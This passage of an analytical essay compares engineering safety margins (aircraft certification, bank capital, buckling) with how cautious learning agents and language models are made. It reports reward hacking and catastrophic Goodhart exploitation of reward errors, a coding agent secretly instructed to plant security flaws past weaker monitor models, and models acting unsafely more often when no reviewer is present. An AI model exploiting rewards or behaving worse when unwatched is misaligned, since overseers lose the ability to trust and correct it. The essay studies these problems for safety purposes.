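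A higher class would have changed the design. The Indonesian investigators concluded that if Boeing had rated the failure as worse than major, it should not have relied on a single sensor. A higher class would also have required a more rigorous analysis of how component failures could combine. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight-hours. That rate just meets the limit for a major failure but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one. If MCAS had needed two independent sensors to agree, the chance of both giving false high readings in the same hour would have been about 1 in 10 billion.

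Some of this was probably honest error. The industry commonly assumed that pilots react quickly, and official guidance supported that assumption. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also had a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

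The FAA was poorly placed to correct the class because it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The redesign the FAA approved in 2020 makes MCAS compare both sensors and activate only once per event.

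### When local rules did better

Risk weights beat the leverage ratio among the US banks, which were mostly simple and had hundreds of failures. Those banks also took their weights from a regulator's table, not from their own models. Many of the large international banks had fewer comparable peers, more complicated assets and more control over the measurement. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show which of these differences mattered most.

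Other evidence better separates the effect of having little data from the effect of letting the regulated party measure the risk. Nobody in the experiments with small samples has an incentive to mislead, so those experiments test only the amount of data. In them, simple rules do better until there are many failures to learn from. The studies of German banks and shared loans examine control of the measurement, and they show a bias towards whatever saves capital. More data would not remove that bias, because it would also help a bank see which estimates are worth lowering.

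Stability is harder to test. The US snow maps rely on future winters resembling past ones, which is an imperfect but fairly reasonable assumption over a few decades. Snowfall doesn't depend on a roof's design load. Bankers, however, move money towards assets with low risk weights, so the weights change the risks they are supposed to measure. A local margin based on past data can then go out of date because regulators have started using it.

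Self-measurement is less dangerous when somebody else can soon check the result. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 1 percent for 10,000 loans and the true figure is 1.5 percent. After a year, a supervisor will see about 150 defaults instead of the predicted 100. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 20. Recessions hit many borrowers at once, so one bad year proves little, but several years of excess defaults would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

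When failures are rare, comparing the manufacturer's estimate with actual failures comes too late. If a manufacturer estimates one failure per 10 million flight-hours and the true rate is one per million, the fleet will fly a million hours, on average, before the first failure. Until then, the regulator can only examine the assumptions behind the estimate, which requires its own engineers and access to the manufacturer's tests.

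## How could a learning agent's caution be scaled in the same way?

Building codes and bank rules use estimates of variability and stakes to set a required margin. A learning agent would have a similar rule if how conservative it was depended on the situation. The first attempts to bring engineering safety reserves into machine learning did not include a number for how conservative the system should be.

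### Safety reserves in machine learning

Varshney wrote the reserve in 2016 as a ratio or a difference, which the designer tries to keep small:

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)  or  max over θ of (R(h, θ) − R*(θ))

Here h is the model, and θ is whatever the designer doesn't know, such as how future patients will differ from those in the training data. R(h, θ) is the model's average loss if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model for that θ. If a diagnostic model's loss is 6 and the best model's loss for the same θ is 4, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 2.

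The formula covers uncertainty explicitly but includes stakes only through the loss. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh also used stakes as a threshold, so that the designer has to reduce uncertainty only if some outcome is severe enough to count as a harm. They let the loss depend on the case as well as on the error, so the same wrong prediction can be a greater loss for one patient than for another. In principle, this allows the margin to vary with the stakes of each case.

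Much of the later work on cautious agents instead used a single number to set how conservative the agent should be. Some researchers saw early on that this number might need to vary. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem a quantilizing agent that adapts its own threshold as it interacts with its environment.

### Four formulas for caution

The impact penalty of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the reward R for taking action a in state s with

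R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing)

Q_i measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after the action, and "nothing" means the agent takes no action. The fraction is the relative change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. The other goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect.

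This fraction is a rough measure of stakes. Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be, which makes it a measure of uncertainty. The product of the two is the margin, the extra reward an action must earn to be worth taking. But λ is the same in every state, so the agent makes the same allowance for error in a familiar situation as in a strange one.

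KL regularisation maximises

average reward − η · KL(policy, reference policy)

where η is the reward needed to justify one unit of departure from the reference policy. The formula has no term for uncertainty about the reward and none for the harm an action could do.

A quantilizer, which Taylor (2016) introduced in *Quantilizers*, ranks the actions in a trusted distribution P by estimated utility and keeps the best ones that together make up a share q of P. It then picks action a with probability

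P(a) / q if a is in the top share, and 0 otherwise.

A pessimistic agent gives each action the score

m(a) − k · u(a)

where m is the mean estimate of its reward, u is the spread of that estimate and k is the conservatism strength. The agent may obtain u by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree.

| Method | Margin | Stands in for spread | Stands in for stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
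| Impact penalty | Extra reward an action must earn | λ, the same in every state | Change in the ability to pursue other goals |
| KL regularisation | Reward needed per unit of departure, η | Nothing | Nothing |
| Quantilizer | The share q from which the agent must pick | Nothing | Average cost of the trusted distribution, if known |
| Pessimistic estimate | Deduction k · u | u, estimated for each action | Nothing, unless the reward counts the harm |

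Like a safety factor, q and k are pure ratios, but λ and η are amounts of reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ or η. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which removed all ability to pursue other goals. The fraction was therefore 1, and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. With a reward of 10, it would have kept going there until λ exceeded 10. So designers can't copy λ or η from one agent to another without first putting their rewards on the same scale.

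Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. This is a sensible way to avoid deploying an agent that is too bold, but it sets caution by what the task allows, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

The pessimistic estimate comes closest to an engineering margin. If the errors are normal with standard deviation u, the true reward falls below the score with probability Φ(−k), the same function that links the reliability index β to the probability of failure. A k of 1.28 gives a 10 percent chance that the reward falls short, and a k of 3.09 gives a 0.1 percent chance. A designer could therefore set k according to the stakes, as codes set β according to consequence class.

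Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 10 with a spread of 3, and another has an estimated reward of 6 with a spread of 0.5. With k at 1.28, the scores are 6.2 and 5.4, so the agent takes the first action. With k at 3.09, the scores are 0.7 and 4.5, so it takes the second. Both results depend on an accurate u and on the shape of the tail, which is as hard to check for rewards as for snow.

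### One KL weight for every prompt

Under KL regularisation, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/η), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reward under the reference policy is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reward under the new policy is also normal, with the same σ and a mean of

μ + σ²/η

The KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2η²).

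Suppose a language model answers two prompts, and the rewards of its possible answers have a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

| Prompt | KL weight η | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| σ = 3 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| σ = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| σ = 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.06 |

With the same η for both prompts, training pushes the policy nine times as far on the second prompt, by either measure. This is desirable if the answers to that prompt really differ more in quality, because there is more to gain. But if the spread comes from error in the reward, training pushes the policy furthest where the reward is least reliable. A structural code does the reverse by letting designers count on a smaller share of a material's average strength when that strength varies more.

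Real rewards contain both. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both prompts, that the first prompt's reward is exact, and that the second prompt's reward contains an independent normal error with a variance of 8. With η = 1, true quality rises by 1 on each prompt. The reported gain on the second prompt is 9, but 8 of that is error. The policy has moved much further from the reference for no extra benefit, and so further into behaviour that nobody has checked. (Errors with a heavy tail can do more damage than this.)

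Keeping the KL divergence constant requires η to be proportional to σ, so the second prompt needs an η of 3. True quality then rises by only a third of a point, so the extra caution loses two thirds of the real improvement. This rule only equalises the departure from the reference policy. For the policy to depart less where the error is larger, η has to rise faster than σ. The designer would also need to know how much of σ is error, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

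Researchers have tried varying the KL weight within a task to improve performance. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight for each pair of answers that people have compared. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) adjusts it for each token, the word or fragment that a model produces at each step. It weakens the penalty where the original model was unsure, so that training can explore alternatives. This makes sense for arithmetic, which the paper used, because a program can check the answer. It would be risky for questions where the reward is also uncertain.

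### Tenfold stakes for a quantilizer

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution cause an average harm of C, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most C/q.

Suppose the trusted distribution comes from clerks whose mistakes cost an average of 10 euros per decision. With q at 0.01, the agent's expected cost is at most 1,000 euros. If every mistake becomes ten times as expensive, C rises to 100, and the designer has to raise q to 0.1 to keep the limit at 1,000. If mistakes become a hundred times as expensive, q has to be 1, and the agent imitates the clerks. If they become more expensive than that, no value of q can keep the limit at 1,000 euros.

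The extra caution reduces performance quickly. If estimated utility is normal under the trusted distribution, the top 1 percent of actions average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and the top 10 percent average 1.75. The first tenfold rise in stakes therefore removes about a third of the agent's advantage over the clerks, and the second removes the rest.

A thin-tailed structure's margin grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so each tenfold rise requires only 2.3s more. Part of the contrast with the quantilizer comes from the choice of unit, since the quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is ln(1/q), which also changes by 2.3 when q changes tenfold. The more important difference is that engineers can keep adding to a dike, while a quantilizer with q at 0.01 starts with a divergence of 4.6, which can't fall below zero.

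The limit of C/q is also a worst case, reached only when all the costly actions are among those with the highest estimated utility. If cost were unrelated to estimated utility, the expected cost would be C for any q, and raising q would reduce performance without making the agent safer. The quantilizer's guarantee requires more caution than the engineers' logarithmic rule because it assumes nothing about where the costs lie, while the engineers' rule depends on an assumed shape for the hazard's tail.

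Quantilization assumes a suitable trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions come from and how a designer should estimate the harm to expect from actions drawn from them. A careless choice weakens the method. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for most goals, a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution favours the larger of two comparable sets of outcomes, as agents that simply maximise do. High-stakes tasks may also be rare or new, with few human decisions to learn from.

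### A fixed target with a changing coefficient

Codes usually fix the reliability target and let the margin differ between materials and places. Overman and Bayati do something similar for an impact penalty. In their method, several weaker models score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is λ times the total difference between those scores and the scores of a safe default action. After every action, λ changes by

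step size × (loss − target)

With a step size of 0.1 and a target violation rate of 5 percent, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and one clean action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices in games. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Highest λ reached | Game reward |
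|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 0 | 54.0 |

The differences in reward are uncertain because results varied considerably between runs. The violation rates were close to their targets, as they were in a very different test, where a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. A target of 10 percent led to flawed code in 9.7 percent of 300 tasks. The designer could therefore use the same target for both tasks without finding a suitable λ for either.

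In the coding test, the agent solved fewer tasks when it was more cautious. It solved 29.0 percent with no penalty and 12.0 percent when it always used the default, a quick solution with no planted flaw. With a target of 5 percent, it solved only 14.3 percent, because the weaker models could not reliably distinguish flawed code from good code.

This λ varies over time but not with the state, so after a violation the agent becomes more cautious about everything, including actions that were never dangerous. The loss in the game counts all violations equally, so a small theft adds as much to it as a serious betrayal.

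The method also learns from failures only after they happen. Its guarantee allows a fixed number of failures beyond the target rate, and the number depends on how far the initial λ is from a safe one. If the gap is ten times the step size, the guarantee allows 11 extra failures. That may be acceptable for rudeness in a game, but not for explosions. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

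*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without such corrections, agents that learned from recorded data and took a desired cost limit as an input often incurred a different cost from the one requested. They exceeded the limit in some tasks, stayed far below it in others, and in some did one or the other depending on the limit. The same setting could therefore be unsafe in one task and needlessly cautious in another. The paper's solution is to tune the input for each task through careful trials, using a statistical model to predict which inputs will keep the actual cost within the desired limit.

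### Caution that depends on the state

A driver needs much more restraint near a cliff than on an empty road. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) give a learning agent restraint that varies with the danger in this way. They first train a backup policy that returns the system to a small region known to be safe. At each moment, the agent may take only actions after which the backup policy could still return the system to that region without an accident. If the agent chooses any other action, the software substitutes the nearest permitted one.

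The agent is therefore free to act while it is far from danger, and the restrictions tighten as it gets closer. In two simulated tasks, keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadcopter through a loop, this method was safe in 100 percent of tests and outperformed every alternative that Yun and colleagues tried. However, the guarantee requires an exact model of how the system moves and makes no allowance for variation, so an unexpected gust of wind could invalidate it. The method also treats every accident as equally unacceptable, so its caution does not scale with the stakes.

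*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a margin to both reward and cost. The agent assumes a low reward and a high cost for actions that are unsafe or missing from its data, much as an engineer assumes a weak material and a heavy load. It judges an action's safety by the largest single cost that follows, with later costs counting for less. One serious accident therefore counts for more than many minor ones with the same total cost, so this measure partly reflects the stakes.

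### Which coefficients measure caution?

Many methods multiply a penalty by a weight, but that weight doesn't always control how cautious the agent is. One test is whether raising the weight would make an agent more careful when it already obeys every rule.

Conservative Q-learning, a common method for learning from recorded data, passes this check. It penalises high estimates of value for actions that the data don't contain, and a larger coefficient lowers those estimates further. But *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-looking coefficient to penalise inconsistencies between the agent's estimates of the value of successive steps. In simple cases, every coefficient above a certain size leads to the same solution, so raising it further adds no caution.

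The penalty coefficient in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is harder to classify. It penalises an agent for exceeding a cost limit during training. The correction is stronger where a change in the policy has little effect on the cost, and weaker where a small change could overshoot. It disappears as soon as the agent is within the limit, and it doesn't change which policy is best. The coefficient controls how quickly the agent gets back within the limit, but the limit itself determines the final margin, so a designer who wanted more caution would have to lower the limit.

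### Risk classes for an agent's actions

Designers can also account for stakes by classifying an agent's actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action for agents at banks and similar firms, graded by reversibility and consequence. The table lists seven of them.

| Class of action | Example | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
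| Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to reverse |
| Draft for a person | Write an email for someone to send | Fully |
| Write internally | Add a note to a case | Yes |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| Change access | Alter permissions | No, and it increases other risks |

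A separate five-tier scale describes autonomy, from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act without approval. On the action scale alone, an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read.

Hsu and colleagues also try to prevent firms from understating an agent's tier. If approval records show that staff accept nearly everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, even though it still asks for permission. A firm can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and checking whether they catch it. Like other risk classes, the tiers describe the kind of risk a firm faces but don't prescribe a safety margin. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to firms and their regulators.

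In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) link an agent's risk tier to the controls it needs. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and the number of people it could affect. A score of 3 on any feature puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, whatever its average. An agent in the lowest tier needs documentation and activity logs, while one in the highest may need outside validation and board approval.

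Under this rule, many harmless features cannot offset a dangerous one, but the rule may put too many agents in the same tier. If each feature had an independent 10 percent chance of scoring 3, 72 percent of agents would be in the highest tier. When Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent as an illustration, four were in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest.

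The scoring is also subjective, as they acknowledge. They gave their typical transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, the lowest score for scope of action, although the scoring guide gives the highest score to agents with full authority to execute transactions. It ended up in a lower tier than a tool that only gives advice but reads regulated data.

Groups of agents are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues give a group the highest tier of any of its members. Hsu and colleagues would classify and test the group as a whole, because agents can do things together that none of them could do alone. For example, one may retrieve account data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it.

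There is still little evidence that such classes prevent accidents, but there is better evidence that models don't reliably make these distinctions without help. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took 157 recorded tasks in which an agent had run into a risk and changed one aspect at a time, such as the number of people affected, the reversibility of the action or the presence of human oversight. It then asked 20 language models what they would do next and used other models to judge whether each answer was safe.

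When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When there was no safe way, and they should have refused, asked or suggested something else, they acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent. Less capable models with downloadable weights did so in 58 to 83 percent. The judges agreed with human reviewers on safety about 79 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but these gaps are large.

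Removing oversight had a particularly strong effect. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original version, it acted unsafely once nobody could review the action before it took effect. When the action affected more people, models acted unsafely in only 14 of 78 such cases.

Some of these models may not have changed their behaviour at all. Sending a doubtful payment is safe if it goes to a reviewer but unsafe if there is none, so a model that acts the same way in both cases will be judged unsafe in the second. In one case, though, Shang and colleagues found that models did change their behaviour. The models at first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but sent it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. The advance approval may justify some of that change, but the data were just as sensitive as before and nobody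 was left to catch a mistake.

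## What happens to a margin when the system optimises against it?

An agent's caution usually depends on estimates of reward or harm, and those estimates contain errors. Engineers make errors about roofs too, but snow is no more likely to fall on a roof whose strength they have overestimated. The comparison between structures and agents first breaks down here, because a learning agent takes the action it rates highest and is therefore more likely to take one it has overrated.

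### One action or a thousand

Suppose that an agent's estimates have independent normal errors, and that its designer has allowed for errors of up to three standard deviations. For a single action, the chance of a larger overestimate is 0.135 percent. For 1,000 actions, the chance that the agent overrates at least one of them by that much is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000 ≈ 0.74

The same arithmetic applies to 1,000 roofs, but an engineer who has badly misjudged one roof still has 999 others that are probably sound. If the 1,000 actions are equally good, an agent that picks the highest estimate always picks the most overrated action, so the error in that action's estimate has a 74 percent chance of exceeding the margin.

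The table shows how this changes with the number of actions. Errors and margins are in standard deviations.

| Actions compared | Chance that the largest error exceeds 3 | Average largest error | Margin that would restore a 0.135% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 4.9 | 5.9 |

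A fixed margin of three standard deviations is ample when the system considers one action but almost useless when it compares a million. Under a normal distribution, the required margin grows slowly with the number of actions because the tail is thin. Under an exponential tail, comparing n actions requires an extra margin of about s·ln n, so comparing ten times as many actions requires as much extra margin as a tenfold rise in the stakes. Under the heavy tail with a = 2, the required margin grows in proportion to the square root of n, so it is about 32 times as large for 1,000 actions as for one.

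Real errors are rarely independent. A thousand rewordings of one answer share most of their errors, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent options. Shared errors give less protection when an agent searches among very different actions.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when we choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

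The bias is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one is then often chosen on its merits. With three options, the bias averages 0.85 standard deviations if they are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original article gave the middle figure as 0.22. In their *Correction to* the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed this to an error in their simulation.

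Shared errors also reduce the bias. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the article's example of two options with the same true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will choose that option. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chance is 50 percent and the bias disappears. A bank that tries several independent risk models and keeps the most convenient one is subject to the same bias.

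Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how the true values vary before anyone has estimated them. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

μ + (estimate − μ) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where μ is the average true value, τ is the spread of the true values and σ is the spread of the errors. Suppose that μ is 0 and that τ and σ are both 1. The highest of 1,000 estimates then averages 4.6, and the formula halves it to 2.3, which is what the chosen option is really worth on average. The formula doesn't need to know how many options there were.

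If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction lowers expectations without changing the choice. A pessimistic agent that deducts the same amount from every estimate also ranks the options the same way, though the deduction may lead it to do nothing. When uncertainty differs between options, the correction can change the ranking. With the same prior, an estimate of 4 with an error spread of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 3 with an error spread of 1 shrinks only to 1.5 and so ranks higher.

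All this assumes that the designer knows the prior and the spread of the errors, and Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. If the designer in the first example thinks τ is 2 when it is really 1, the corrected estimate for the best of 1,000 options is still 1.4 too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, in effect a local margin, to make the correction less sensitive to the prior. The formula also assumes thin tails. If errors have a much heavier tail than true values, an extremely high estimate is almost entirely error, and halving it is far too small a correction.

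### High reward at a small KL divergence

KL regularisation leaves the estimates unchanged and penalises the agent for moving away from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty may give no protection when the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, defined as one that falls more slowly than any exponential.

Consider a policy that behaves exactly like the reference policy, except that with a small probability ε it produces an answer whose measured reward is above some very high value t. This adds at least about ε·t to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

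ε · ln(ε / P(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the reference policy produces such an answer. The table keeps ε·t at 10 and makes the extreme answers rarer but more extreme.

| Probability ε | Reward threshold t | KL divergence if P(t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if P(t) = exp(−t) (exponential tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

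Under the heavy tail, the policy keeps its gain in measured reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy falls towards zero. A larger KL weight η doesn't solve the problem, because some policy with rarer and more extreme deviations will make the penalty negligible again. The policy also produces no real benefit, since it behaves like the reference policy in all but one of 100,000 cases. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law.

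The proof assumes that the measured reward has a heavy tail and the true value a light one, but not that the errors are independent of the true value. It shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think an agent trained with a KL penalty would more likely let both its reward and its divergence grow, which might still bring real gains. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence, a common alternative.

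Weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed and that the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers. For mediocre answers, within one standard deviation of the average, the reward has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The quality of the agent's answers therefore stays within about one standard deviation of the average, however strictly it selects for score.

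### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards were approximately normal and the larger model's were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring text using a method for attacking language models. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was so unnatural that the reference model would almost never have written it. A policy that used this text 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves a large gain in reward at a small divergence.

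The evidence is reassuring about those two models but fairly narrow. They are small by current standards, and no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Profit is a more worrying reward because financial returns are known to have heavy tails. A trading agent rewarded by profit might meet the conditions of the proof if the errors in its measure of profit were heavy-tailed too. Its designer could cap the reward, but the agent would then have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

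*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which can give much more weight to answers that have become many times likelier. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the measured reward bounded for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones. That class excludes power laws such as 1/t³, although the penalty also rises in the table's example.

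Even when errors in the measured reward have light tails, a KL penalty doesn't depend on whether that reward is correct. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, training makes the one with the higher measured reward more likely, even if it is worse.

Another approach puts the margin into the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to give low scores to answers that a policy might otherwise exploit. KL regularisation greatly improved the policy's performance with an ordinary reward model but reduced it with the pessimistic one. This suggests that a margin aimed at overrated answers can reduce performance less than a general restriction on how far the policy changes, at least under the amount of optimisation in those experiments.

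### How much search can the data support?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated reward overoptimisation in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect the fall came from errors that depend on the true value, since the reward models they tested had light tails.

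Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. In their theory, the greatest possible real gain is roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm. Ten times as much data raises the useful limit on K by only about 2.3.

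K also measures how widely the agent searches. If a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward, its KL divergence is conventionally calculated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 for 8,192 answers. A KL limit therefore restricts how many options the agent can search, and the right limit depends on how much the reward model has learned.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 judgements from a 70-billion-parameter model, then measured the highest real gain each could support. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of judgements, explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for one based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the experiment gives stronger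 evidence that returns diminish steeply than it does for either logarithmic formula. If p is 1, the formula predicts that 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by only 40 percent.

The theory assumes that true quality is normally distributed, and the experiments used a model's judgements instead of people's. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training a new policy. A policy that keeps learning may find errors that never appear in a fixed set of 8,192 answers.

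The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time, so more feedback probably won't help indefinitely. The effect of model size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion, and another in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, scoring higher but producing worse real results. A designer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will need a larger margin or a smaller one.

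### Structures that are too well optimised

Structural engineers face a version of this problem when they design thin metal panels with stiffening ribs. Such a panel can buckle as a whole, or its skin can buckle between the ribs. Suppose the whole panel would buckle at 120 tonnes and the skin at 80. The designer can move metal from the ribs to the skin until both would buckle at about 100 tonnes. By a simple calculation this is the most efficient panel, because no metal is used to make it stronger against one kind of buckling than the other.

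In a real panel the two kinds of buckling interact. A slight wave in the skin makes the whole panel less stiff, so it bends a little, and the bending deepens the wave. The optimised panel may then collapse well below 100 tonnes because of an imperfection that would hardly have mattered in the original design. *Mode Interaction in Structures* traces the theory from van der Neut's work on a column, through Koiter's general treatment, to Thompson and Hunt's theory of buckling modes that occur at the same load. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues later tested five aluminium panels they had designed with optimisation software, and all five showed significant interaction between buckling modes when they failed.

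Better manufacturing helps less than one might expect. In a common case that Koiter analysed, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size, so an imperfection one eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss. Lattice domes can also be very sensitive to imperfections. One in Bucharest collapsed at an estimated 40 percent of the load that theory predicted for a perfect dome.

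The optimisation removes whatever is unnecessary according to its model, including reserves against dangers that the model leaves out, much as an agent exploits errors in its reward. However, the imperfections don't respond to the design. The optimiser makes the structure more vulnerable to dents, but it doesn't search for the worst dent.

Thin cylinders, such as rocket tanks, have many buckling modes at nearly the same load even if nobody has optimised them. When tests showed them buckling far below the theoretical load, engineers turned to lower-bound factors, which reduce the theoretical strength to about the lowest level seen in tests. NASA's guide *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (1968) gives this factor for cylinders under end-to-end compression:

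1 − 0.901 · (1 − exp(−√(r/w) / 16))

If the cylinder's radius r is 100 times its wall thickness w, the designer may count on 58 percent of the theoretical strength. If it is 1,000 times the thickness, the figure falls to 22 percent. This local margin grows as the structure becomes more sensitive to defects. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* that unavoidable manufacturing defects still make the strength of tubes such as wind turbine towers highly variable.

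A lower bound from cylinder tests is useful as long as new cylinders have defects similar to those in the tested ones. An agent's test results are harder to extend to new cases, because the worst error found when it compared 100 actions does not limit how large its error could be when it compares a million.

### Margins that allow for selection

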